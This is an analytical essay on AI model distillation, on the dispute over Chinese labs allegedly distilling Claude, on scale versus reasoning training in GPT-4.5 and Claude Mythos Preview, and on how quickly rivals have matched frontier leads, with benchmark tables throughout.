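In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on what a "teacher" model produces. Suppose the teacher has read the text $x$ and gives each possible next token $v$ the probability $p_T(v \mid x)$. In the strict sense of the term, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. Its own probabilities are $p_S$, and training reduces

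$$L_{\text{strict}} = -\sum_v p_T(v \mid x)\,\log p_S(v \mid x)$$

In the loose sense, the student sees only the token $y$ that the teacher actually wrote, and training reduces

$$L_{\text{loose}} = -\log p_S(y \mid x)$$

If the teacher gives "bug" a probability of 0.7, "error" 0.2 and "fault" 0.1, a strict student gets all three numbers at once, while a loose student gets one word, usually "bug". If the teacher samples words from these probabilities, the loose loss averages out to the strict loss over many samples, so the loose student can learn the same thing but needs more text.

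Rivals have to use the loose form of distillation. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that companies selling access to their models do not give customers the information needed for the strict form. Some people use the word even more broadly, and scaling01 notes that it can cover having a stronger model judge a weaker one's answers.

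The student learns the teacher's behaviour, so if the teacher checks its work after every change to the code, the student learns to do that too. It also learns accidental habits, which is why some Chinese models say they are Claude, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026). The student's developer does not learn how the teacher's developer built the training environments, what it rewarded, or which experiments failed. When the teacher's developer releases a better model, the student's developer has to copy again or work out the method itself.

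Besides access to a teacher, distillation requires a large set of prompts. Lambert estimates that the datasets contain around a million prompts with good answers, and says finding the prompts is now often the hardest part. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers have seen a teacher's answers make a student worse, and Olmo 3's developers had trouble switching to stronger teachers.

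### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek's R1 is the best public example because DeepSeek published results for the models trained on its outputs. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by an earlier stage of R1. Epoch AI describes this as distillation in the strict sense, but DeepSeek's own paper describes ordinary training on text. The results therefore show what a rival can get from a model's written answers when those answers include the reasoning.

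| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition problems easier than the AIME's, but lost nearly two thirds of the AIME score. On GPQA Diamond, it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The largest student did well on all three tests, but it is smaller relative to R1 than the table suggests. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token but stores 671 billion, about 21 times the student's 32 billion.

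The training took very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the examples came to about 4 billion tokens. One pass through them takes the largest student about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP by the formula $C \approx 6ND$, or a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. That excludes pretraining, which Alibaba had already done and which took far more compute. DeepSeek's examples taught a pretrained model to use its knowledge differently, and could not have replaced pretraining.

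### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI looked for a more general figure, because a developer with less compute can keep up through distillation only if the saving is large enough. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

R1's students give very different answers depending on the test. Judged by MATH, distillation replaced several orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, and judged by GPQA Diamond it replaced only several times as much. Evidence from broader sets of tests is patchy:

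- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats six as an upper limit for the contribution of distillation.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only 56% of comparisons, but some benchmarks show a much bigger difference.

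One of these figures counts tokens and the other counts parameters, and neither converts exactly into compute. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not ten-fold. A developer that cares only about a few narrow skills can save much more.

Student models with narrow skills make it harder to measure a lag with benchmarks. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be fitted to particular tests. Kimi K3's results fit this pattern. scaling01 put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on Artificial Analysis's index, in which agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight. On the broader Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Distillation could explain the difference,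 but Moonshot could also have produced it by concentrating its reinforcement learning on the skills that the first index measures.

### Why a student still needs reinforcement learning

Lambert thinks distillation matters less than people assume, mainly because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. This training uses the model's own attempts, and another model's attempts can't replace them. Generating the attempts is most of the cost, so a follower has to pay for that itself and build its own environments.

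This is especially important in long tasks. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Otherwise, it has to recover from its own mistakes, but the teacher's transcripts mostly contain different ones.

According to Lambert, distillation helps most when a developer moves into a new field. The developer collects problems and a strong model's solutions, then trains its own model on them until that model succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work. Much work remains after that before the model comes close to GLM-5.2 or K3. He expects distillation to matter less over time as reinforcement learning contributes more of the final performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes a similar view and argues that Chinese progress would not slow much without distillation.

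A student model can surpass its teacher if its developer keeps improving it. Lambert's example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was once better than Anthropic's larger Opus model. He believes much of Sonnet's strength came from Anthropic distilling Opus internally. If so, training on Opus's answers gave Sonnet a good start, and Anthropic's further work would account for the rest of its strength.

### Anthropic's allegations

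Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic said this broke its terms and its ban on use in China, and that it had identified each company with high confidence. The last column of the table applies Lambert's rough assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

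| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers for reinforcement learning, politically safe answers | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding and tool use | 130–325 billion |

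Anthropic concluded that these companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic competes with all three and supports limits on chip exports to China, and outsiders can't check its logs. The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much the models improved.

Lambert accepted the figures but disputed their importance. He thought the volume was enough to improve Moonshot's and MiniMax's post-training meaningfully, since Olmo 3's comparable dataset had 20 billion tokens, but he did not consider it crucial to their abilities. He called the effect on DeepSeek negligible. That may be slightly too dismissive, because DeepSeek had turned Qwen models into reasoning models with about 4 billion tokens. But DeepSeek used those tokens to teach a single skill, while the alleged exchanges with Claude served several purposes, and by 2026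 it had long had its own reasoning data.

Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. If this is accurate, a follower already set up for distillation needs about a day to start copying a new model, and the months in its lag come from the work after that.

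The skills Moonshot was allegedly interested in match those on which K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 two months later. This fits the idea that copying shortened the lag, but it doesn't show by how much. In August, Lambert judged that Fable 5 came out too late for K3 or GLM-5.2 to have been trained on its outputs.

### Replies and countermeasures

OpenAI had made similar accusations in a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Moonshot did respond about K3, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that the model's gains came from original changes to its architecture.

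That month the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over large-scale covert distillation. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* relates that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and added that distillation was common in both countries. The ministry was right that it was common in both. For example, the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because K2.5 is an open model.

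The dispute grew in September. Anthropic now attributed nearly 200 million exchanges to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*. The US government published an advisory that named six companies. China again rejected the charges, though The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that China did not answer the claims about individual companies.

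By mid-October the United States had still not put any of these developers on its Entity List for distillation. The list restricts exports to the companies named on it. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic had meanwhile stopped users from altering a conversation's history, to make Claude's reasoning harder to extract, and had separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones.

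These defences may have had some effect. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, Zhipu relied on distillation enough that restricting it helped delay the model. But this is one anonymous source's account of one model, and that month Zhipu did release GLM-5.4, which it says matches models several times its size.

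Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports both views. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that stopping distillation completely would cause a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies that lack the data of large ones such as ByteDance. The evidence better supports the view that distillation is only one factor. It lowers followers' initial costs, but no public measurement shows that it accounts for most of their progress.

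### Copying scale and copying method

Distillation seems to work better on a lead that comes from a method than on one that comes from scale. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved 55.5% of the AIME problems, more than o1-preview's 44.6%. On GPQA Diamond it scored 49.1%, far below o1-preview's 73.3% and slightly below GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model. The small model learned to work through problems from a few billion tokens, but it missed much of what a larger model knows.

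This is probably because a large training run stores many separate facts and patterns in the weights. Each answer reveals only a few of them, and a small student model can't hold them all. A way of reasoning, however, appears in nearly every answer. The student may already be able to reason that way sometimes, in which case the examples just make it do so more often.

A large student model removes the limit on size, and K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The amount of text is also less of an obstacle than it was. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, the exchanges Anthropic reported in February come to at most 3% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The nearly 200 million exchanges it reported in September would come to 2 to 5 trillion tokens, or between a seventh and a third of that text. However, several companies shared that total, and Anthropic said in February that such requests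 concentrated on its models' most distinctive skills, so they would add little of the general knowledge that comes from pretraining.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution draws a similar distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects measures against distillation to slow some Chinese companies' intermediate releases, because they affect post-training. He thinks the limits on renting chips abroad, which the United States introduced on 19 November, should do more to delay the large pretraining runs that new flagship models need.

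The lead in agentic coding first came from new methods, and it is probably becoming harder to copy from a model's outputs. A rival can begin by training its model on Claude's answers, but it still has to build its own harness and run its own reinforcement learning, which requires more compute as the leading companies scale up their own. A company can make copying harder still by restricting who may use its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

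## GPT-4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview: larger training runs after reasoning models

Reasoning models gave developers a second way to use training compute, and for a while it was the better one. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, five months after o1-preview. It came from a much larger pretraining run, without reasoning training. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and seems to have scaled up both pretraining and reasoning training. Mythos Preview probably led its rivals in general capability, which GPT-4.5 never did, but how long it led depends on the test, the rival and the starting date.

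### GPT-4.5 arrived behind smaller models

OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model so far but did not publish its size or training compute. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access, wrote that it had used roughly ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4.

The table compares GPT-4.5 with reasoning models from the previous three months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and the other scores come from the developers. OpenAI published the o1 scores in September 2024. The o3-mini scores are for its highest reasoning setting.

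| Model | Released | ECI (90% interval) | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 141.5 (138.6–142.8) | 87.3% | 79.7% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) | 61.3% | 78.2% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) | 36.7% | 71.4% |

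GPT-4.5 was still the best model without reasoning training. It scored about 2 points above Epoch AI's trend for such models. That trend had been rising by 6 points a year, so GPT-4.5 was about four months ahead of it. But it scored 6 points below the trend for reasoning models.

Scores for OpenAI's own models give a rough idea of how much each kind of training helped. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129.4. GPT-4.5 scored 8.3 points higher than that, and the reasoning model o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o, scored 13.3 points higher. So reasoning training on a smaller model seems to have raised the score more than the larger pretraining run did. Part of GPT-4.5's gain presumably came from improvements in OpenAI's pretraining methods rather than from size.

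GPT-4.5's larger size did help with knowledge. OpenAI reported that it scored 62.5% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o and 47.0% for o1.

That advantage was expensive. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $15 and $60 for o1 and $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model with nearly the same ECI score (137.5), and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API. It did so on 14 July, four and a half months after the model's release. Kan and colleagues call GPT-4.5 a failure.

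### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It scored 150 on the ECI, 12 points more than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks it probably used less training compute. The reason has to do with what reinforcement learning costs. A model with $N$ active parameters needs about $2N$ operations to write a token and another $6N$ to learn from it, so a run over $T$ tokens costs roughly

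$$C_{\text{RL}} \approx 8NT$$

The same budget therefore allows ten times as many attempts on a model a tenth of the size. According to Epoch AI, additional reinforcement learning was giving better returns than additional pretraining at the time. But OpenAI could not scale it up immediately, because it needed suitable problems and trial runs, and it faced competition. A smaller base model let OpenAI do more reinforcement learning in the time it had. Epoch AI expected this saving to be temporary, because once developers use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, better models again need more total compute.

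GPT-4.5 is therefore weak evidence against large models. OpenAI had a cheaper way to get the same improvement when it sold GPT-4.5, and it never released a version with full reasoning training.

### What is known about how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, rumours circulated in San Francisco about two newly pretrained models, which Kan and colleagues identify by the code names Capybara (Anthropic) and Spud (OpenAI). Spud became GPT-5.5. Leaked material described Capybara as a new tier of Claude models, larger than Opus, and Mythos Preview appears to be the first model in that tier.

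It is uncertain how much larger Mythos Preview is than Opus. scaling01 repeats a figure of 10 trillion parameters for Mythos Preview but labels it a rumour. Michael Truell's remark about model sizes suggests that Opus and OpenAI's GPT models are close in size to a Cursor model with 1.5 trillion parameters. If both figures are right, Mythos Preview has six or seven times as many parameters as Opus. Its training compute need not have grown in proportion if it is a mixture-of-experts model. Kan and colleagues write that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much as Opus per token. That fits a model several times larger, though Anthropic may also have charged more because few customers could buy it. They add that Mythos Preview solves problems with fewer tokens, so the difference in cost per task is smaller.

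Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the training without giving the model's size or compute. It lists web text, public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models, and "substantial" post-training. It gives more detail about the jump in capability, which Anthropic measured with the AECI, its own version of the ECI. The AECI adds many internal benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared directly with public ECI scores.

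Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of its best models up to a chosen date and a second line to the scores of those after it, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across the three dates it tried. The second group has so few models that Mythos Preview strongly affects the result. Mythos Preview's score is also imprecise, because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it.

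Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to "human research". In interviews, the people involved told the company that the models available at the time had not helped them much. Anthropic calls the details research-sensitive and does not publish them, but says it gave external reviewers more of them.

This explanation does not separate the contribution of ideas from that of compute. Anthropic's safety policy required it to check whether AI was already speeding up AI research, so it was comparing human work with AI assistance. A better recipe for a very large pretraining run or a new form of reinforcement learning would both count as human research. Still, Anthropic refers to specific advances that it wants to keep secret, which suggests that it did more than use more compute.

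### A large jump for Anthropic and a smaller one for the field

On Anthropic's scale, Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of the company's earlier trend, according to *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026. But the trend included only Anthropic's models. To compare Mythos Preview with everyone else's, the analysis estimated its public ECI in three ways:

- With the benchmarks that Epoch AI uses and Anthropic had reported, the estimate was 160.4, about one month ahead of the industry's trend.
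- After replacing one doubtful coding benchmark and adding a few others, it was 161.5, about two months ahead.
- Converting Anthropic's score directly gave 161.

scaling01 also arrived at 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166.

The two results are consistent because Anthropic had been behind. In Epoch AI's September data, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a score of 155.0, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released a month before Mythos Preview, has 158.6. A score of 161 for Mythos Preview is 6 points above Opus 4.6 and 2.4 above GPT-5.4 Pro, so more than half of Anthropic's gain went to catching up with OpenAI. At the industry's usual 14 points a year, Mythos Preview is about five months of progress ahead of Opus 4.6 and two months ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro.

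The coding scores behind these estimates may be too high. OpenAI had found at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified to be faulty. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on the full set, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty tasks, which is hard to do without having seen the answers. Anthropic maintains that memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement. SWE-bench Pro is supposed to be harder to memorise, but Anthropic's detector found more signs of memorisation there than on SWE-bench Verified. Either the training data contained the answers or the detector is unreliable. Leaving out SWE-bench Pro lowers the 161.5 estimate by 0.9 points.

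### OpenAI's match, and the confusion over cyber tests

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That was too little time to copy anything, so the two companies had been working in parallel.

The first comparisons came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert over ten hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 later did so in 2 of 10. The two models completed almost the same number of steps on average. On CyberGym, which requires a model to write code that triggers a known flaw, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* concluded that the two were level and at most a month or two ahead of the trend in this field.

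A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explained why that conclusion was premature. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, saved during its development, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. In the UK institute's tests, that version completed a harder simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had ever done. Some of the first benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

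Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Most of them test the development of exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a known weakness. The April version of Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5). GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview within weeks, but on exploits no rival in Epoch AI's comparison had matched the April version by 11 June. If the trend continued, a typical leading model would reach the April version's level in about November 2026 (90% interval: July 2026 to May 2027).

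It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also far ahead at finding weaknesses. In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record across 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, so they were searching much harder than before. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

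OpenAI matched the score on the general index immediately, though with a more expensive version of its model. The table gives the date each rival first reached an ECI of 161, or its best score by 1 September 2026 if it had not.

| Developer | Model and ECI | Date | Months from 24 February | Months from 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 23 April 2026 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, 157.3 | not by 1 September | over 6.2 | over 4.8 |
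| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 157.1 | not by 1 September | over 6.2 | over 4.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, 156.2 | not by 1 September | over 6.2 | over 4.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, 155.2 | not by 1 September | over 6.2 | over 4.8 |

GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much per token as the ordinary GPT-5.5, which scored 158.7. Three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI matched it with a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 161.1 on 9 July. These scores have intervals of several points, so "level" here means that the scores are too close to tell the models apart.

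Google's position partly reflects which models it chose to release. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and Epoch AI's data include only smaller Google models between then and September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Google was ahead of the Chinese developers on another index by late November, but that does not show when Google matched Mythos Preview.

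### How close Kimi K3 came

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, so Moonshot also relied on a larger model. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. It was among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. But 24 of the benchmarks tested agents or image understanding, and none tested cybersecurity or serious mathematics. scaling01 accepts that K3 had caught up in coding but rejects the claim that it had caught up more broadly.

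K3 also came third on Artificial Analysis's index. Artificial Analysis (2026) put K3's cost at $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. K3 was no longer cheap for a Chinese model, since GLM-5.2 cost $0.32.

K3's ECI seems to have moved closer to Mythos Preview's since July, rising from a provisional 155.5 to 157.3 in September, with an interval from 154.7 to 159.7. However, Fable 5's score rose from 160 to 162.5 over the same period, so K3 went from 4.5 points behind Fable 5 to 5.2. If the estimate for Mythos Preview rises similarly, K3 is no closer to it than before. The intervals for K3 and Mythos Preview overlap slightly, so K3 was very probably, but not certainly, behind Mythos Preview.

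### Forecasts for Chinese developers

scaling01's forecast of March 2027 came from a trend line through the best models of all Chinese developers. Separate lines for the two fastest-improving companies give earlier dates.

| Developer | Forecast date | Months after 7 April 2026 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1–10.6 |
| Zhipu AI | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6–12.5 |
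| All Chinese developers | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 | 8.7–14.4 |

It is a little odd that either company should get there before the country as a whole, but this happens because their separate lines are steeper. Zhipu's line is uncertain, according to scaling01. The two companies' recent luck is also less likely to last because they were picked for being the fastest. Zhipu's chief executive was about as optimistic in June. *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that he told Elon Musk a GLM model would be in Mythos's class before the first quarter of 2027.

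No published result shows that a Chinese or open-weight model had reached Mythos Preview's level by the beginning of December 2026. The best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index in late November was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 47 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so these scores are a poor measure of progress since July.

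Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. By that estimate, GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best American models of February or March, just before Mythos Preview.

K3.1 Pro may have come close to Mythos Preview's level. K3 was 4 or 5 points short, and Moonshot has been gaining about 14 points a year, so it would have needed about four months from July to catch up. Unless K3.1 Pro reached that level, Chinese models were nearly eight months behind Mythos Preview by the end of November, and the lag was still growing. Tom's Hardware expects the general gap to widen to as much as nine months because of tighter limits on chips and distillation.

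### What changed because Anthropic restricted access

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work. It said that the same skills could help attackers, and that its safety policy did not require the restriction.

Rivals therefore could not study the model's behaviour or train on its answers, but they learned from the announcement that a model could do these things and how it scored. In the six weeks before the announcement, when Anthropic's staff already had an early version, outsiders had only rumours.

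Meanwhile, Anthropic could use the model for its own research. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thinks this sped up its overall progress by less than a factor of two, because experiments also need compute. When Anthropic investigated early claims that the model had made major discoveries, it found that the contributions were smaller than people had thought. A private model can thus help extend a lead, but Anthropic estimates that the effect was still moderate, and only Anthropic can check that estimate.

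Restricted access also makes it unclear when the lead began. scaling01 notes that the version Anthropic's staff had in February may not have been as good as the one in the system card. The public could first use an Anthropic model of about this level on 9 June, when Fable 5 came out. scaling01 suspects that Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 Pro came out after the February version and the April announcement, but a month and a half before Fable 5.

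Anthropic therefore had no lead in general capability that spring among the models ordinary customers could use. OpenAI had the best of these from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro in March until the release of Fable 5. Anthropic sold Opus 4.7 and 4.8 during that period, and wrote that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026).

*How good is Mythos?* points out that dating Mythos from its announcement can exaggerate its lead. Analysts date other models from their general release, but many developers give selected companies access weeks earlier or announce results months ahead, as OpenAI did with o3.

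scaling01 sees a bias in the opposite direction. If American companies hold back their best models, a Chinese company that matches their public ones looks closer to the frontier than it is. In July scaling01 thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably finished training stronger models already, and that more thorough safety testing in the United States might add another month to the real gap. These are guesses.

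Outside measurements of Mythos Preview are also less reliable because the model is not public. Epoch AI's September table has no score for it, so every estimate of its ECI relies on results that Anthropic selected or on a conversion from Anthropic's own scale. The lack of public access also caused the confusion over the two versions. If the model had been public, any tester could have checked which version they were using and run the harder tests themselves.

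### Was it the size?

Anthropic very likely used a larger base model for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic, like every other developer, had also had another year to improve its reinforcement learning. NVIDIA and OpenAI said that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 on a cluster of 100,000 of NVIDIA's newest chips. Kan and colleagues say that their statement refers only to reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI did the pretraining elsewhere.

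By 2026 the basic method of reinforcement learning on reasoning was public, so spending more compute on it was a scaling advance, like a larger pretraining run. It is harder to separate the effect of compute, in either pretraining or reinforcement learning, from the effect of whatever Anthropic's researchers discovered.

Even with full records, it would be hard to divide the credit among the training stages, because they may make each other more effective. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's occasional successes more frequent, a larger base model gives it more successes to build on. Testing this would require smaller and larger base models, each with and without reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models from 2024 and early 2025 cover three of these four combinations.

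| | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller base | GPT-4o: 129.4 | o1: 142.7 |
| Larger base | GPT-4.5: 137.6 | no released model |

If the two gains add up, the missing model would have scored 151. The industry's trend did not reach that level until about the end of August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. If the gains reinforce each other, the missing model would have scored higher. This calculation is rough because the models differ in ways other than size and reasoning training, but it suggests why developers went back to larger base models once they could afford to train them to reason.

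OpenAI, with GPT-5.5, is the closest example of a rival with similar resources and its own methods. It had also enlarged its base model, for the first time since GPT-4.5 according to Kan and colleagues. scaling01 cites estimates of around 3 trillion parameters, well below the rumoured size of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5, at least in its Pro version, matched Mythos Preview on the general index. OpenAI therefore reached that level without Anthropic's secret advances and, if the rumours about size are right, with a smaller model.

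GPT-5.5 stayed behind on exploits, a gap that could have come from model size, Anthropic's discoveries or more training on security problems. I think scale, counting both stages of training, explains more of the general jump than any single new method, because the two companies that enlarged their base models that spring reached about the same level within weeks of each other. Estimating how much scale contributed would require Anthropic's compute figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

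## Which kind of lead rivals have closed faster

Rivals have closed leads from new methods faster than leads from larger training runs, judging by public dates. The table lists the number of months between the leader's announcement or release and the rival's. For general language models, the measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) where scores exist. Epoch AI published most of the scores used here for models released up to 2025.

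| Lead | Main source | First match by a well-funded rival | First open-weight match | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | scale | Gopher, December 2021: 19 months (7 to the finished model) | OPT-175B, May 2022: 23 months, and only just | published test results |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | method | none dated | RoseTTAFold, June 2021: 6.4 months, ten points short | TM-score |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | mostly scale | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024: 11.7 months | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024: 13.8 months, 0.3 points short; Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024: 16.3 months | ECI |
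| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | method, published | none dated | Boltz-1, November 2024: 6.4 months (12 to 30 months for antibodies) | developers' and independent tests |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | method | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025: 4.3 months | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 4.3 months | ECI |
| o1, December 2024 | method | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025: 3.4 months | Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025: 7.2 months | ECI |
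| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | method, data and engineering | GPT-5.5, April 2026: 5 months | Kimi K2.6, April 2026: 4.8 months | engineers' preference; agent tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | mostly scale | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026: 0.5 months | none by the start of December 2026: over 7.8 months | ECI, estimated |

Well-funded rivals took 19 months to match GPT-3 and nearly 12 to match GPT-4, but only three to five months to match the two o1 models and Opus 4.5. Open-weight developers took at least 14 months to match either GPT model and four to seven months to match each of the other three.

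Mythos Preview fits only half of this pattern. OpenAI matched it on the general index within weeks, using a model it had been building in parallel, but open-weight developers had not matched it after nearly eight months. GPT-4.5 isn't in the table because smaller reasoning models had already passed it when it came out. Any list of leads also leaves out the large training runs that produced no lead and the new methods that never worked.

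GPT-3 and GPT-4 are also the oldest language models in the table, so the difference could be due to the year rather than the source of the lead. Two pairs of cases from similar dates help a little to separate these explanations. GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 both date from 2020, and the lags by publication date were 19 and 6.4 months. But DeepMind had finished Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and the Baker laboratory had RoseTTAFold working five and a half months after DeepMind's announcement. By these dates, the two lags are nearly the same, and RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2.

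The other pair is Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI closed the scale lead faster than the method lead, while open-weight developers closed the method lead faster. Which lead a rival closes faster may therefore depend on whether it already has the compute.

### The same rivals, chasing GPT-4 and o1-preview

A fairer comparison uses the same companies for both kinds of lead. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the ECI, and o1-preview scored 135.2. The table shows how long four companies took to release a model with about each score. The figures come from Epoch AI's data and, for Meta's Muse Spark, Epoch AI's later scores.

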